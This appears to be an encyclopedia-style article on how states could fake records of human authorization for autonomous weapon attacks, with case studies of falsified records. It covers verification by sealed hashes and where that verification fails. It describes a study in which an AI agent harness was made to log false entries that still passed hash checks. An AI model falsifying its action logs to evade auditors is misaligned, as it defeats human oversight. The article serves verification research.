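# Fabricated human authorization in weapon engagement records

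## Engagement records and the human decision they are meant to prove

Fabricated human authorization is false evidence in the stored data on a weapon's attack that a person ordered the attack. Researchers have proposed arms control treaties that would require a human to decide on every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and the main proof of compliance would be records kept by the state that fired. A state that had let a machine choose the target would then have a reason to fake a human command in its records.

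An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against a chosen target. The engagement record is the stored data on what the operator saw, what commands were given and by whom, what the weapon did, and when each of these happened. An engagement command is the operator's input ordering the weapon to attack a particular target. The operator gives it from a control station, a console that may be far from the weapon. The recording state operates the weapon and keeps the record. A treaty organization, an international body comparable to the one that polices the ban on chemical weapons, would check compliance. An authorization is fabricated when the record shows a human engagement command that nobody gave for that engagement before the weapon attacked. No treaty yet requires a human decision behind every attack or obliges states to keep such records, so every scheme for checking compliance is still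 a proposal.

Suppose that a drone fires at 14:03:27.4, and its owner later produces a record showing that Operator A gave an engagement command 2.3 seconds earlier, at 14:03:25.1. The record appears to show that a person decided to fire and the drone carried out the order. But the drone may have chosen the target itself, and someone in the recording state may have added the command. The damage on the ground and the returning drone would be the same in either case, so the dispute is about whether Operator A did anything at 14:03:25.1.

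### One weapon, two modes

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) counted about 40 countries that possess armed uncrewed aircraft and around 30 that produce or develop them. Jürgen Altmann is a retired physicist at TU Dortmund University who has worked on disarmament since the 1980s. A person at a control station watches the video from these aircraft, assesses the scene and picks the target. In an autonomous weapon, the onboard computer picks the target. The airframe, sensors and missiles can be identical in both cases. The only difference is whether the control software waits for a human command before it fires.

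Gubrud and Altmann (2013) noted in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that a weapon the US Defense Department calls semi-autonomous may already find, track and rank targets by itself, and control the attack once the operator gives the go signal. Making it fully autonomous could take no more than a software switch.

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be far easier to police, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns or mounting points under the wings. Altmann considers such a ban the best option for verification but unachievable, since too many countries own these vehicles and will not give them up. Armed forces would find software inspections much too intrusive, and a state could upload a different version of the software as soon as the inspectors had left.

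Gubrud and Altmann thought monitoring might catch the development and testing of autonomous weapons. A militarily potent weapon would need long development and testing under full autonomy, which a state would struggle to hide on a large scale. The argument has probably lost force since 2013, because it works best if the ban comes before the programmes, and a state that has finished testing has much less to conceal. In November 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaigning organizations cited growing reports that armed forces were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons.

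### What the control station would record

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each attack after it has happened. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that includes scientists working on technical safeguards, and called their proposal a conceptual sketch. Altmann restated it in 2024 with some changes. The proposal requires an accountable person to select the target and decide to attack for each use of force by a remotely operated weapon, and the state must be able to show this later.

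For the 14:03 attack, the control station would store the video and other data shown on Operator A's screen, so an inspector could see what A could have known. Another camera would film the console and A's hands on the controls. The record would also hold the commands as the console received them and identity codes for the operator and the commander who answers for the attack, though one person may fill both roles. The codes might be stored, encrypted, in physical keys that the two must control at all times, and the weapon would not work without those keys.

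The physical actions required of the operator also matter, because a camera cannot film a decision. Gubrud and Altmann suggested that a treaty could require an unmistakable action to select the target whenever the screen leaves doubt about which one is meant, and another to start the attack. It could also prohibit control by brain-computer interface, which would leave the camera no action at the controls to film.

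The system would save a segment of this data stream as the primary record. In the 2013 version, the segment covers the selection and engagement commands and the moments just before them. The 2024 version extends it until shortly after the engagement command. The recording state would keep the segment and, in the short term, share only a code and a time. Altmann rejects live monitoring by outsiders because it could impede military action and give an enemy chances to gather useful information.

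### Sealing the record

The code is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from data of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits whether the input is a single word or an hour of video. The same input always gives the same output, and changing a single bit of the input gives a quite different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a video from its hash, or to find two different inputs with the same hash, though such pairs must exist because there are more possible videos than strings of 256 bits. The difficulty of finding these pairs matters here because the suspected forger writes the record. A state that could build two records with the same hash, one containing Operator A's command and one lacking it, could decide afterwards which to produce.

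A hash alone does not protect a record from the state that computed the hash, because that state can edit the record and compute a new hash for the edited version. To protect the record, the original hash must be held where the state cannot alter it. A hash held this way is called a seal.

Gubrud and Altmann would fit the control station with a "glass box", a recording device whose hardware and software are known to everyone. The box would store the hash with a time stamp showing when Operator A issued the engagement command. They call the pair a use of force identifier. For the 14:03 attack, it would consist of a string of seemingly random characters and the time 14:03:25.1. The time stamp can be trusted only as far as the clock and the people who can set it.

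Inspectors from the treaty organization would visit periodically, confirm that the box worked and was properly installed, and copy its identifiers into a repository. Until that visit, the hash sits on the recording state's premises. Strictly speaking, it is not yet a seal, and its safety depends on how well the box resists tampering. Altmann's version would shorten the wait by having the control stations pass their codes to a national server, from which the treaty organization would download them over a secure channel. However, this would add another machine under the state's control.

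The drone would carry its own glass box, which would detect the shot, either with a built-in sensor or through a signal from the weapon, and log the time, 14:03:27.4, along with a hash of the data the drone generated. Immediately after the engagement, the control station would send its identifier over the communication link, and the drone's box would store that too. Inspectors could then confirm that this drone and this console were in contact at the time. They could also check that the command came before the shot, as it must have if it caused the shot. A record that put Operator A's command at 14:03:29 would fail this check. The disputed record passes because it puts the command 2.3 seconds before the shot.

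This arrangement does not work for weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, because the box an inspector would read is destroyed too. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. The scheme then loses much of its independence, because both halves of the evidence come from one console with one owner. He says researchers still have to devise the rules for these weapons.

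Neither paper uses digital signatures, which later proposals for trustworthy records rely on heavily. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The signing device computes it from the data being signed, so a signature on one command is not valid for another. The kind of identity code Gubrud and Altmann describe shows whose key the console read, while a signature on the command would show that A's key had processed that specific command.

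### Comparing the record with its seal

The last step comes months after the attack, though Altmann thinks it seldom needs to take much longer than a year. The treaty organization asks for the original record of an engagement that it has picked at random or that another party has challenged, perhaps because the weapon seemed to react faster than a person could. The recording state hands over the record. The organization runs it through the hash function that produced the seal and compares the result with the seal.

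If someone added Operator A's command to the file in the weeks after the attack, the two hashes will differ and reveal the alteration. If the false command was already in the data when the glass box computed the hash, the hashes will match and the seal will authenticate a false record. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and aimed for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge. In 2024 Altmann still listed cheating, and countermeasures against it, as a subject that needs systematic study.

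The time stamps in the repository are legible, so a thief who stole it could learn when each control station had fired. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that the thief would find only gibberish, which is true only of the hashes. They also expected a state to reveal chosen details of an engagement and withhold the rest. A single hash over the whole slice can only be checked against the whole slice, so a state that wanted to withhold one sensitive image would have to hash the parts separately from the start. Both faults could probably be fixed by encrypting the times and hashing in pieces.

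Altmann considers the technical and financial burden low. Armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, and hashing software is widely used. He sees political will as the main problem.

### The diplomatic position in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces the talks from a 2013 decision to convene experts, through the creation of a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, to the group's 11 guiding principles of 2019. The group began drafting elements of a possible instrument in 2024 and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026.

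The convention's Seventh Review Conference took up that result in Geneva in November 2026. The states agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, the Turkish outlet Anews reported, but failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, Anews also reported. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. Because the convention works by consensus, a single state can block binding rules.

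The group's drafts have changed on whether to ask for records. The December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), had no wording on traceability or record-keeping. Its nearest provision obliged states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may break the laws of war. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* noted that some participants in talks before the March 2026 session complained that earlier language on traceability had disappeared. The July draft included traceability again. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed its paragraph 39(c), which called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate.

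The word "traceable" would have done little for engagement records even if it had been kept. In the automatic transcript of the September debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate says that it is a technical term for the ability to reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's output. She adds that it generally has nothing to do with tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision maker, and proposes to refer simply to explainability. Utrecht University's delegate came closer to addressing engagement records, suggesting a sentence under which states should retain records, such as operational logs, sufficient to review how the weapons had functioned. Under that wording, a state would keep the logs for its own use, without sealing them or showing them to outsiders.

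Several states that wanted a traceability requirement said the adopted text has none. Brazil, Norway, Ireland and Cuba all regretted its loss at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil added that all previous drafts had contained such language, but the December 2025 draft did not. None of the four mentioned a duty to keep records in its place.

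The larger gap is that the rule engagement records would serve does not exist. The December 2025 draft referred to limiting the number of engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously, which assumes that some attacks will have no engagement command behind them. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said just before the adoption that it understood the text not to require constant direct human control. In the same transcript, the chair explains that the group's definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. That capability is the hardest fact for inspectors to establish about a drone that can switch modes in software.

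A narrower treaty would still leave states much of their motive to fabricate records. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and allow others under restrictions. If the 14:03 target was a person, a state under such a rule could still escape the charge of breaking it by producing a record in which Operator A gave the order.

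## What counts as a fabricated authorization

Operator A's command authorized the 14:03 attack only if a person gave it, meant it for that attack, and gave it before the drone fired. An authorization is fabricated if the engagement record shows a command as authorizing an attack but any of these conditions fails.

Taken literally, this definition also covers honest mistakes. If a faulty console clock recorded a late command at 14:03:25.1, the record would be as false as a forged one. "Fabricated" implies intent to deceive, so "error" is the better word for such a case, though an inspector who had only the record could not tell an error from a fabrication.

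A state could also hide an autonomous attack by keeping no record of it, but that would be concealment rather than fabrication, because the file would contain no false command. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI software that acts on a company's behalf, for instance by sending emails. If the log that should contain an approval is lost, Zhao's auditor reports that the question cannot be decided, since someone may have given the approval, and lists the loss as a separate fault.

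### Inserted, replayed, backdated and post-dated commands

An inserted command is one that no operator gave. In the 14:03 case, this would mean that A gave no command. The forger has to make the screen video, the view of A's hands and the key code agree with a press that never happened, and A's whereabouts at 14:03 also have to be consistent with that press.

A program can also insert a command into the record. Suppose the control software shows a target to A, waits ten seconds for an objection, then attacks and logs an approval under A's name. A may have been watching the whole time but gave no command, so the software inserted the approval. If the software instead logs that ten seconds passed without an objection, the record is true, and it documents an attack that a person supervised but did not order. Gubrud and Altmann would prohibit such attacks except by certain defensive systems,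 such as those that intercept missiles and shells that arrive too fast for a person to react.

A replayed command is a genuine command from one occasion that the state presents as the authorization for another. For example, A might have ordered an attack on a different vehicle at 11:40 that morning, and the state presents that command as the order for 14:03. A's hands, key and screen would be real, but the video would show the wrong vehicle, probably in the wrong place and light. If the state reused the morning's data unchanged, the two records would have the same hash. If it changed the data, an inspector could still ask for the 11:40 record and compare the footage.

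A backdated command is given after the attack but recorded with an earlier time. Suppose the drone fires on its own at 14:03:27.4, and at 14:05 a commander orders A to press the button. A obeys, perhaps believing that the target was a good one. If the record puts the press at 14:05, it is true, and the treaty organization can see that no human command came before the attack. If it gives 14:03:25.1 instead, the authorization is fabricated. A's agreement makes no difference, because refusing at 14:05 could not have prevented the attack. The operator, the key and the target are all genuine, so inspectors would have to find the forgery in the timing. For example, the screen video might already show smoke from the attack at the recorded time of the press. An outsider who held the record's hash before 14:05 could rule the forgery out.

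A post-dated command is one that an operator gives in advance and the state labels with a later time, so that it can be attached to an attack nobody yet knows about. Operator A might give it at 09:00, with no target in view, for use whenever a drone next attacks on its own. Unlike a replayed command, it never authorized any attack. A record made at 09:00 cannot contain what A would have seen during an attack at 14:03, so its video has to be vague or come from somewhere else.

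### Approving an area, and hitting the wrong target

Some attacks follow a real human decision, but not the one the proposed treaties require. Suppose that at 13:30 a commander approves attacks on any armed vehicle within one map square between 14:00 and 15:00, and a drone finds one at 14:03. The commander named no specific target. This is normal for autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person operating one may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

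In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) argues that a commander could take real responsibility for attacks by authorizing them in advance. Devitt borrows the idea from medicine, where patients write advance care directives for a time when they can no longer make decisions. Commanders would train with a weapon, work through its fast decisions in slowed-down simulations, and then sign an "advance control directive" authorizing a set of future actions. Devitt reasons that careful deliberation should take place beforehand because it cannot speed up to match the pace of machine combat. The proposal sets no specific legal requirements, and Devitt leaves open whether the weapons can be predictable enough for it.

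A record that accurately describes the 13:30 approval is true. Under the convention that Gubrud and Altmann want, which would require a human decision for each use of force, the attack would still be a breach, though an openly documented one. Under a treaty that accepted Devitt's directives, it could be legal. Existing law does not settle the matter. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found major disagreements about how much human involvement the laws of war require. The parties would therefore be arguing about the meaning of human control rather than about a forgery. The state would be fabricating an authorization if it relabelled the commander's approval as an order, given at 14:03:25.1, to attack that particular vehicle.

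Inspectors could also check much less if a treaty accepted approvals of this kind. Zhao allows one approval to cover a batch of emails if the company's policy permits it, but the approval in Zhao's example names the recipient and identifies each attached document by its hash, so an auditor can match every email to it. The commander's square on the map identifies no vehicle, so an inspector could confirm only that the attack happened inside the square and within the hour.

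Another difficult case is a genuine command followed by an attack on something else. Suppose A orders an attack on a truck and the missile hits a bus. If the missile missed, there was one engagement, A commanded it, and the record is true as long as it shows the truck as the target. If the drone's software switched targets after A's command, there was a second engagement that nobody commanded. Offering the truck command as authorization for the attack on the bus would be a kind of replay, even though the command and the attack were only seconds apart.

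To tell whether the drone missed its target or switched to another, inspectors would need the drone's own data, which the recording state keeps. Gubrud and Altmann would require operators to control target selection so firmly that unintended engagements are nearly impossible, and to refuse to use a weapon that does not allow this. That would avoid part of the problem, because the state would have to answer for hitting the bus even if its record were truthful.

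### Approval within seconds

A nominal approval is a real command, given in time, by an operator who exercised little or no judgment. The reported cases involve software that proposes targets for people to approve, not weapons that choose and attack targets themselves, but the operator's role is similar to what A might be doing at 14:03.

The best-known reports concern Lavender, which the journalist Yuval Abraham described in April 2024 as an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes a source who said that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp", normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target to check that it was male before authorizing a bombing. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that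 human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

The Israeli military denies this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that the "system" in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage.

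Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) judged the military's account and that of Abraham's source at least partly consistent. This is plausible, because the military was describing its rules and the source was describing what people did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

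American accounts are similar. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. The software, the Maven Smart System, could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The US military says that commanders always make the final call, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that AI is not making lethal decisions. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law holds commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI to make them.

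If A approves the 14:03 target two seconds after it appears, a record of that approval is true, not fabricated. The record could show how long A had and what was on the screen, but Zhao lists what an approver understood among the things that cannot be established even from complete records. Under Gubrud and Altmann's much stricter standard, a commander must hold fire unless they have enough information to tell combatants from noncombatants without relying on machine assessment. A 20-second check of a machine's suggestion would fail that standard, but the failure would be one of judgment, and the record of it would still be truthful.

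Nominal approval also removes much of the reason to forge. If we combine figures from two different armies, four people working eight-hour shifts could approve 5,000 targets a day at 20 seconds each. A state that can put someone at a console to click in time can get genuine records with little effort. Forgery becomes useful when even a click is impossible, for instance because the enemy has jammed the link or the drone must fire before a person could respond. Altmann thinks speed is probably the strongest military motive for autonomous attack, since a machine can react within a fraction of a second, while a remote operator needs seconds for communication and perhaps minutes to think.

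### From a matching seal to a human decision

Suppose the treaty organization obtains the record of the 14:03 attack and its hash matches the seal. Altmann writes that the match would prove the record's authenticity. To conclude that A decided on the attack, an inspector would have to accept all of the following:

1. The record has not changed since the glass box computed its hash.
2. The data was true at that moment.
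3. A person gave the command at the console, and that person was A.
4. The command was for this target.
5. The command came before the shot.
6. The drone fired because of the command.
7. A exercised some judgment in giving it.

A matching hash is very strong evidence that the record has not changed, but by itself it is not evidence for anything else on the list.

A record can be false even if no one has altered it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Hearsay*, a study of the programs that run AI agents and also log what the agents did. They had one such program protect its log with a chain of hashes, then made it log falsely. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hashes checked out in all 28 runs because the program computed them from a log that was already false. A separate log, which the program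 could not write to, exposed the falsehood in every run.

Reading the records carefully helped only a little. Dai and colleagues made small, careful changes to 115 other records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Human readers, three to a record, flagged 37% of the altered records by majority vote and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. One AI model caught 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. These were text logs of programming tasks. A video of A's screen and hands is probably harder to alter convincingly, so the rates may not apply to engagement records.

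Zhao gives a more general argument by comparing two possible histories of the 14:03 attack. In the first, A presses the button. In the second, A does nothing, and the state's software feeds a false press to the console before the glass box computes the hash. If the inspector receives the same record and seal in both cases, any rule must return the same verdict, and a verdict that A gave the command would be wrong in the second history. Zhao proves that under these conditions no reliable rule can confirm that a person approved an action when only the party under suspicion recorded the approval. The proof rules out certainty, but it does not measure how difficult the second history would be to stage, and some records could still make staging difficult.

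The order of the two time stamps is also weaker evidence than it looks. The console's 14:03:25.1 and the drone's 14:03:27.4 come from clocks on equipment that the recording state runs. If the console's clock were three seconds slow, a command that A gave after the shot would appear to come before it. The timing would also fit a drone that chose the target itself and fired just after A happened to press the button. In that case A's authorization would be genuine, because a person gave the command in time, but it would have played no part in the attack.

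The code stored on the drone does not fill this gap. The control station sends it only after the engagement, so its presence is evidence that the link worked, but not that a command came earlier. A drone that had chosen its own target could also receive the code seconds after firing. To show that the command came first, the drone would have to store some trace of it before firing, and inspectors would have to trust the drone's record of the sequence.

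Gubrud and Altmann promised a trail that is hard to forge, not full proof, and in 2024 Altmann claimed only an "adequate degree of certainty". By that standard, a seal is useful if the hash leaves the state's hands quickly. To fake an authorization, the state would then have to make the screen video, the view of the operator's hands, the key codes and both time stamps agree before the hash left, instead of having months to do so. Neither paper estimates how hard this would be. Altmann proposed testing the scheme in simulations, and the study of cheating he called for could start with those tests.

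## Documented cases of inserted and backdated records

Nobody has publicly documented a fabricated authorization for an autonomous attack. The closest evidence comes from other fields, where people inserted, altered or misdated entries in records that outsiders had to trust. Records from a secret American bombing campaign, a British accounting system and a Russian laboratory database each resemble the record of the 14:03 attack in some ways. These cases help explain how such falsification fails, but they can't show how often it succeeds, because all three were discovered.

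### Strike reports from the bombing of Cambodia

Between March 1969 and May 1970, American B-52 bombers flew more than 3,600 sorties against North Vietnamese bases and supply areas in eastern Cambodia, a neutral country. President Richard Nixon ordered the campaign, called Operation Menu, and kept it secret from the public and most of Congress.

The US military controlled every record of the raids. For each one, planners requested a strike on a cover target in South Vietnam near the border through the ordinary system. The real target in Cambodia went through a separate channel open to very few people. Radar operators on the ground in South Vietnam then guided the bombers to the real target and told them when to release their bombs, so most of the aircrew did not need to know where they were.

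Hal Knight, an Air Force major who had supervised one of the radar sites, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1973 that after each raid he destroyed the documents that gave the Cambodian coordinates and reported a strike on the cover target. The ordinary records therefore listed real flights with false locations. Bernard Nalty's official Air Force history, *Air War over South Vietnam, 1968–1975* (2000), also describes the double reporting.

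The bombing leaked within two months, when the *New York Times* reported raids in Cambodia in May 1969, but the false reports stayed hidden for almost four years. Knight, who had left the Air Force, wrote to Senator William Proxmire about them in January 1973, and the committee held hearings that July. The Defense Department then acknowledged the raids. It had earlier given the committee classified statistics showing no B-52 strikes in Cambodia before May 1970. The officials who compiled those figures may have believed them, since the ordinary system contained no other figures.

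The department argued that everyone who needed accurate reports had received them through the special channel. Officials also said open acknowledgement would have forced Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, to protest. Neither point explains why a Senate committee responsible for the armed forces received the false figures.

Operation Menu is the only one of these cases that involves a state's records of its own attacks. Knight's reports were false when he filed them, so a hash computed then would always have matched them. But they were easier to check than a fabricated authorization would be, because they gave the wrong place, and anyone who could visit eastern Cambodia could have found the craters. The record of the 14:03 engagement would give the right place, and nothing on the ground would show whether Operator A had given the command.

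The human decisions behind the raids were also real, and the false reports hid them. A fabricated authorization would instead record a decision that nobody made. Both kinds of falsification depend on people keeping quiet. Operation Menu relied on staff at several radar sites for 14 months, and one of them eventually disclosed the falsification in a letter. Software that logged false commands automatically would need fewer people, and perhaps none at the console.

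### Entries in a subpostmaster's name

In 2000 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system for recording sales and keeping accounts, across its branches. The subpostmasters who ran many of the branches were contractually responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed more cash than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference and often accused the subpostmaster of dishonesty. Between 1999 and 2015 more than 900 people were wrongfully prosecuted, mostly by the Post Office. A group of subpostmasters sued, and *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) gives the court's findings on the system.

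Fraser noted that the Post Office did not operate Horizon. ICL, which the Japanese firm Fujitsu later absorbed, designed and ran it. The Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for audit data, and the parties disputed whether Fujitsu's charges had discouraged it from asking.

The Post Office told the High Court (2019) that several safeguards protected Horizon's data. Horizon rejected any customer session, or "basket", in which sales and payments did not add up to zero. It numbered the baskets in sequence, so that a missing or duplicated one would stand out, and gave each a digital signature that would reveal later changes. It then copied the baskets to an audit store and applied a digital seal. For many kinds of transaction, the Post Office also compared its records with those of its clients, such as banks.

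These measures had the same gap as the seals proposed for control stations, because they could not show who had entered a basket. The system applied its own signature and the subpostmaster held no secret key, so an entry someone else made in a subpostmaster's name could pass every check.

The court therefore had to decide whether Fujitsu or the Post Office could insert, edit or delete branch data, and whether they could do so without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu support engineer, testified that his team could add entries through a branch's own terminal, which made them look like the subpostmaster's work. The judge accepted his evidence. A paper prepared for the Post Office board after the judgment summarized the findings that Fujitsu had broad ability to edit branch data remotely, under "inadequate" controls. The Post Office had conceded before the trial that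 Fujitsu could edit the data remotely. Post Office staff could inject transactions only when physically present in a branch.

An entry of this kind has the same form as an inserted command, but the motive was different. Fujitsu's support staff had this access to repair faults, and the court did not find that they used it to frame anyone. The remote entries also did not cause all the missing money. According to the board paper, the court found a "material risk" that bugs in Horizon could have produced the shortfalls.

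The safeguards did not raise the alarm, and it took people many years to expose the problem. The subpostmasters knew what they had and had not keyed in, had money and sometimes their liberty at stake, and kept pressing until a court examined the system. Roll could then explain from the inside what the support team was able to do.

Operator A is in a much weaker position than the subpostmasters, who could count the cash in the till and see that it did not match the screen. Even with that evidence, they spent years failing to persuade an organization that trusted its computer. Operator A may never see the record that attributes an attack to A, has lost no money, and takes orders from the state that made the record.

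Control of weapon records could also be divided, as it was between the Post Office and its supplier. A contractor may write and maintain the software in a control station. If its engineers have access to the records, a state could vouch for a false record in good faith, because its own officials may not know what the contractor can do. The treaty organization would need to know everyone who could write to the glass box, including the contractor's staff.

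### How the Moscow laboratory's data reached investigators

The Moscow anti-doping laboratory tested athletes' urine and kept the results in its laboratory information management system (LIMS), a database. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a foundation that coordinates the fight against doping in sport, copied the database in January 2019. In *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), a case against Russia's national anti-doping body, three arbitrators at the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided whether the copy was authentic.

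In 2016 Richard McLaren, appointed by WADA to investigate, reported that the laboratory had falsified results in its database, LIMS, to protect Russian athletes on instructions from the state. When a first test suggested doping, a deputy sports minister decided whether to protect the athlete. If he chose to, the laboratory stopped its analysis, reported the sample as negative and changed the result in LIMS. McLaren drew on allegations by Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director.

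In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA an extract of the database covering January 2012 to August 2015. The extract contained suspicious first results that the laboratory had neither reported nor followed up. WADA (2021) explained that it wanted the database itself to prosecute athletes who had benefited from the scheme. In September 2018 WADA lifted its declaration that RUSADA was breaking the anti-doping code, on condition that RUSADA and the sports ministry ensure that WADA received an authentic copy of the data by the end of the year.

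By then neither RUSADA nor the laboratory's former managers had control of the computers. The Russian Investigative Committee, a state body that investigates crimes, had secured the laboratory in 2016. A WADA team landed in Moscow on 17 December 2018 but left without the data because the two sides could not agree on access. A second team worked in the laboratory from 10 to 17 January 2019 and left with more than 23 terabytes of data.

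The state under suspicion therefore held the records, knew that inspectors wanted them, and knew roughly when the inspectors would arrive. A state that had to hand over the record of the 14:03 attack would be in much the same position.

### Planted, altered and missing messages

LIMS included a message service for the laboratory's staff. In August 2019 the Russian sports minister, Pavel Kolobkov, pointed WADA to messages in which Rodchenkov and his deputy, Timofey Sobolevsky, seemed to discuss money for manipulating results. He argued that the two men had extorted bribes from athletes and coaches. If that had been true, the suspicious results in the database might have come from the extortion rather than from doping.

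WADA's investigators and two forensic experts from the University of Lausanne compared the 11,227 messages in the database from Moscow with those in the whistleblower's earlier copy. Ten of the Moscow messages did not appear in the earlier copy, and three had different contents. Moscow's version was also missing 25 messages that were in the earlier copy.

One of the altered messages was dated 14:35:45 on 7 June 2013. In the whistleblower's copy, Evgeny Kudryavtsev, who ran sample reception, sent Sobolevsky a single word, "OK". In the Moscow version, the message had the same number and time, but the sender was Rodchenkov, who told Sobolevsky to keep three numbered samples out of the reports and take his bonus home. Because the false message replaced a real one, the total number of messages stayed the same and the time looked natural.

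Deleting the 25 missing messages helped the forger just as much. The messages implicated Kudryavtsev, who had testified in other cases that Rodchenkov was lying. In one message, from an exchange that the award dates to October 2014, Kudryavtsev passed on an instruction to enter a time of receipt in November 2013 on a sample's custody form. Whoever deleted the messages therefore removed evidence of an earlier backdating while also setting back the database's clock.

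The three altered messages gave themselves away in several ways, none of which depended on the whistleblower:

- The database numbered its messages in order. Sorted by time, the altered messages fell out of numerical order, which happened nowhere else in either version.
- A separate table logged what each user did. Someone had deleted its entries for the messages, but the experts recovered them, and they still held the original words and the original recipients.
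- Some of the new texts were too long for the space that the old ones had occupied, so the database split them and stored the pieces in two places. The experts found no other messages split in this way.
- The sequence in which the software had written data to the table, together with the times of modification, placed the changes between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019.

The arbitrators relied on the whistleblower's copy for the ten extra messages and the 25 missing ones. They reasoned that other evidence had already proved some alterations, and that WADA had held this copy since October 2017, more than a year before the changes.

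RUSADA replied that the messages were the same in every version on the laboratory's server, including versions recovered from deleted data. Under cross-examination, one of the Russian experts, Dmitry Kovalev, accepted that this was true only of data that still existed in those versions. It was not true of the deleted entries that WADA's experts relied on.

WADA's lawyer then asked RUSADA's independent expert, Paul Wang, how the older messages could have reached the deleted space of the later database if they had never been real. Wang suggested that the whistleblower might have put them there. When the chairman pointed out that nobody had offered evidence of this, Wang said he had no other explanation. The arbitrators treated his inability to offer another as compelling evidence that the differences came from deliberate changes.

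### A clock set back to 2015

The laboratory's system administrator set a server's clock back to 2015 four times in a month. RUSADA accepted that he had carried out the activities WADA's experts identified, but denied that they were improper.

| Actual date | Clock set to | Work done under the false date |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | 12 November 2015 | Creating and deleting files in the LIMS system |
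| 17 December 2018 | 11 August 2015 | Formatting the LIMS server's second disk |
| 8 January 2019 | 23 May 2015 | Replacing the database with an earlier version, deleting 632 database files and changing the dates of others |
| 16 January 2019 | 19 August 2015 | Formatting a disk and overwriting free space on a separate server |

A file's date normally comes from the clock of the computer that saves it, so work done in December 2018 with the clock set back would seem to date from 2015, when Rodchenkov was running the laboratory or had only just resigned. After the change on 8 January, the replacement database appeared to have been on the server since May 2015. The last change was made while WADA's team was in the building copying the data.

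On 17 December the administrator also deleted at least 450 backups of the database and overwrote the free space on the main disk, which destroyed any data left there by earlier deletions. He then deleted the log entries for these commands. WADA's compliance committee said the attempt to make the changes look like work from 2015 had almost succeeded.

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where it is stored. The contents stay on the disk until other data overwrites them, and a specialist can often recover them. The administrator overwrote the LIMS server in December, before the January deletions, which probably explains why so much from January survived. WADA's experts recovered deleted scripts, small programs that had exported data and imported it again while the clock was wrong, which gave whole tables false dates. WADA's compliance committee noted that the Russian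 authorities had offered no explanation for the scripts.

The experts also recovered two deleted backups, from 6 and 9 January. The earlier one matched the whistleblower's copy, and the later one matched the database that WADA received. Between the two dates, a female track athlete's recorded ratio of testosterone to a related hormone dropped from above 4:1 to 2.3:1, which was too low to prompt an investigation. A skater's positive result for the banned diuretic furosemide and the confirmation of a curler's abnormal hormone ratio disappeared. This comparison used only material from the Moscow server, so it did not depend on the whistleblower's copy being authentic.

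When the administrator finished on 8 January 2019, he tried to return the clock to the correct date but swapped the day and month, entering 01.08.2019 instead of 08.01.2019. The server's clock jumped to 1 August, almost seven months ahead. Any file the server saved before he corrected the mistake would have carried a future date. A swapped day and month is much more likely to come from a person typing than from a clock fault.

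### The Russian explanations and objections

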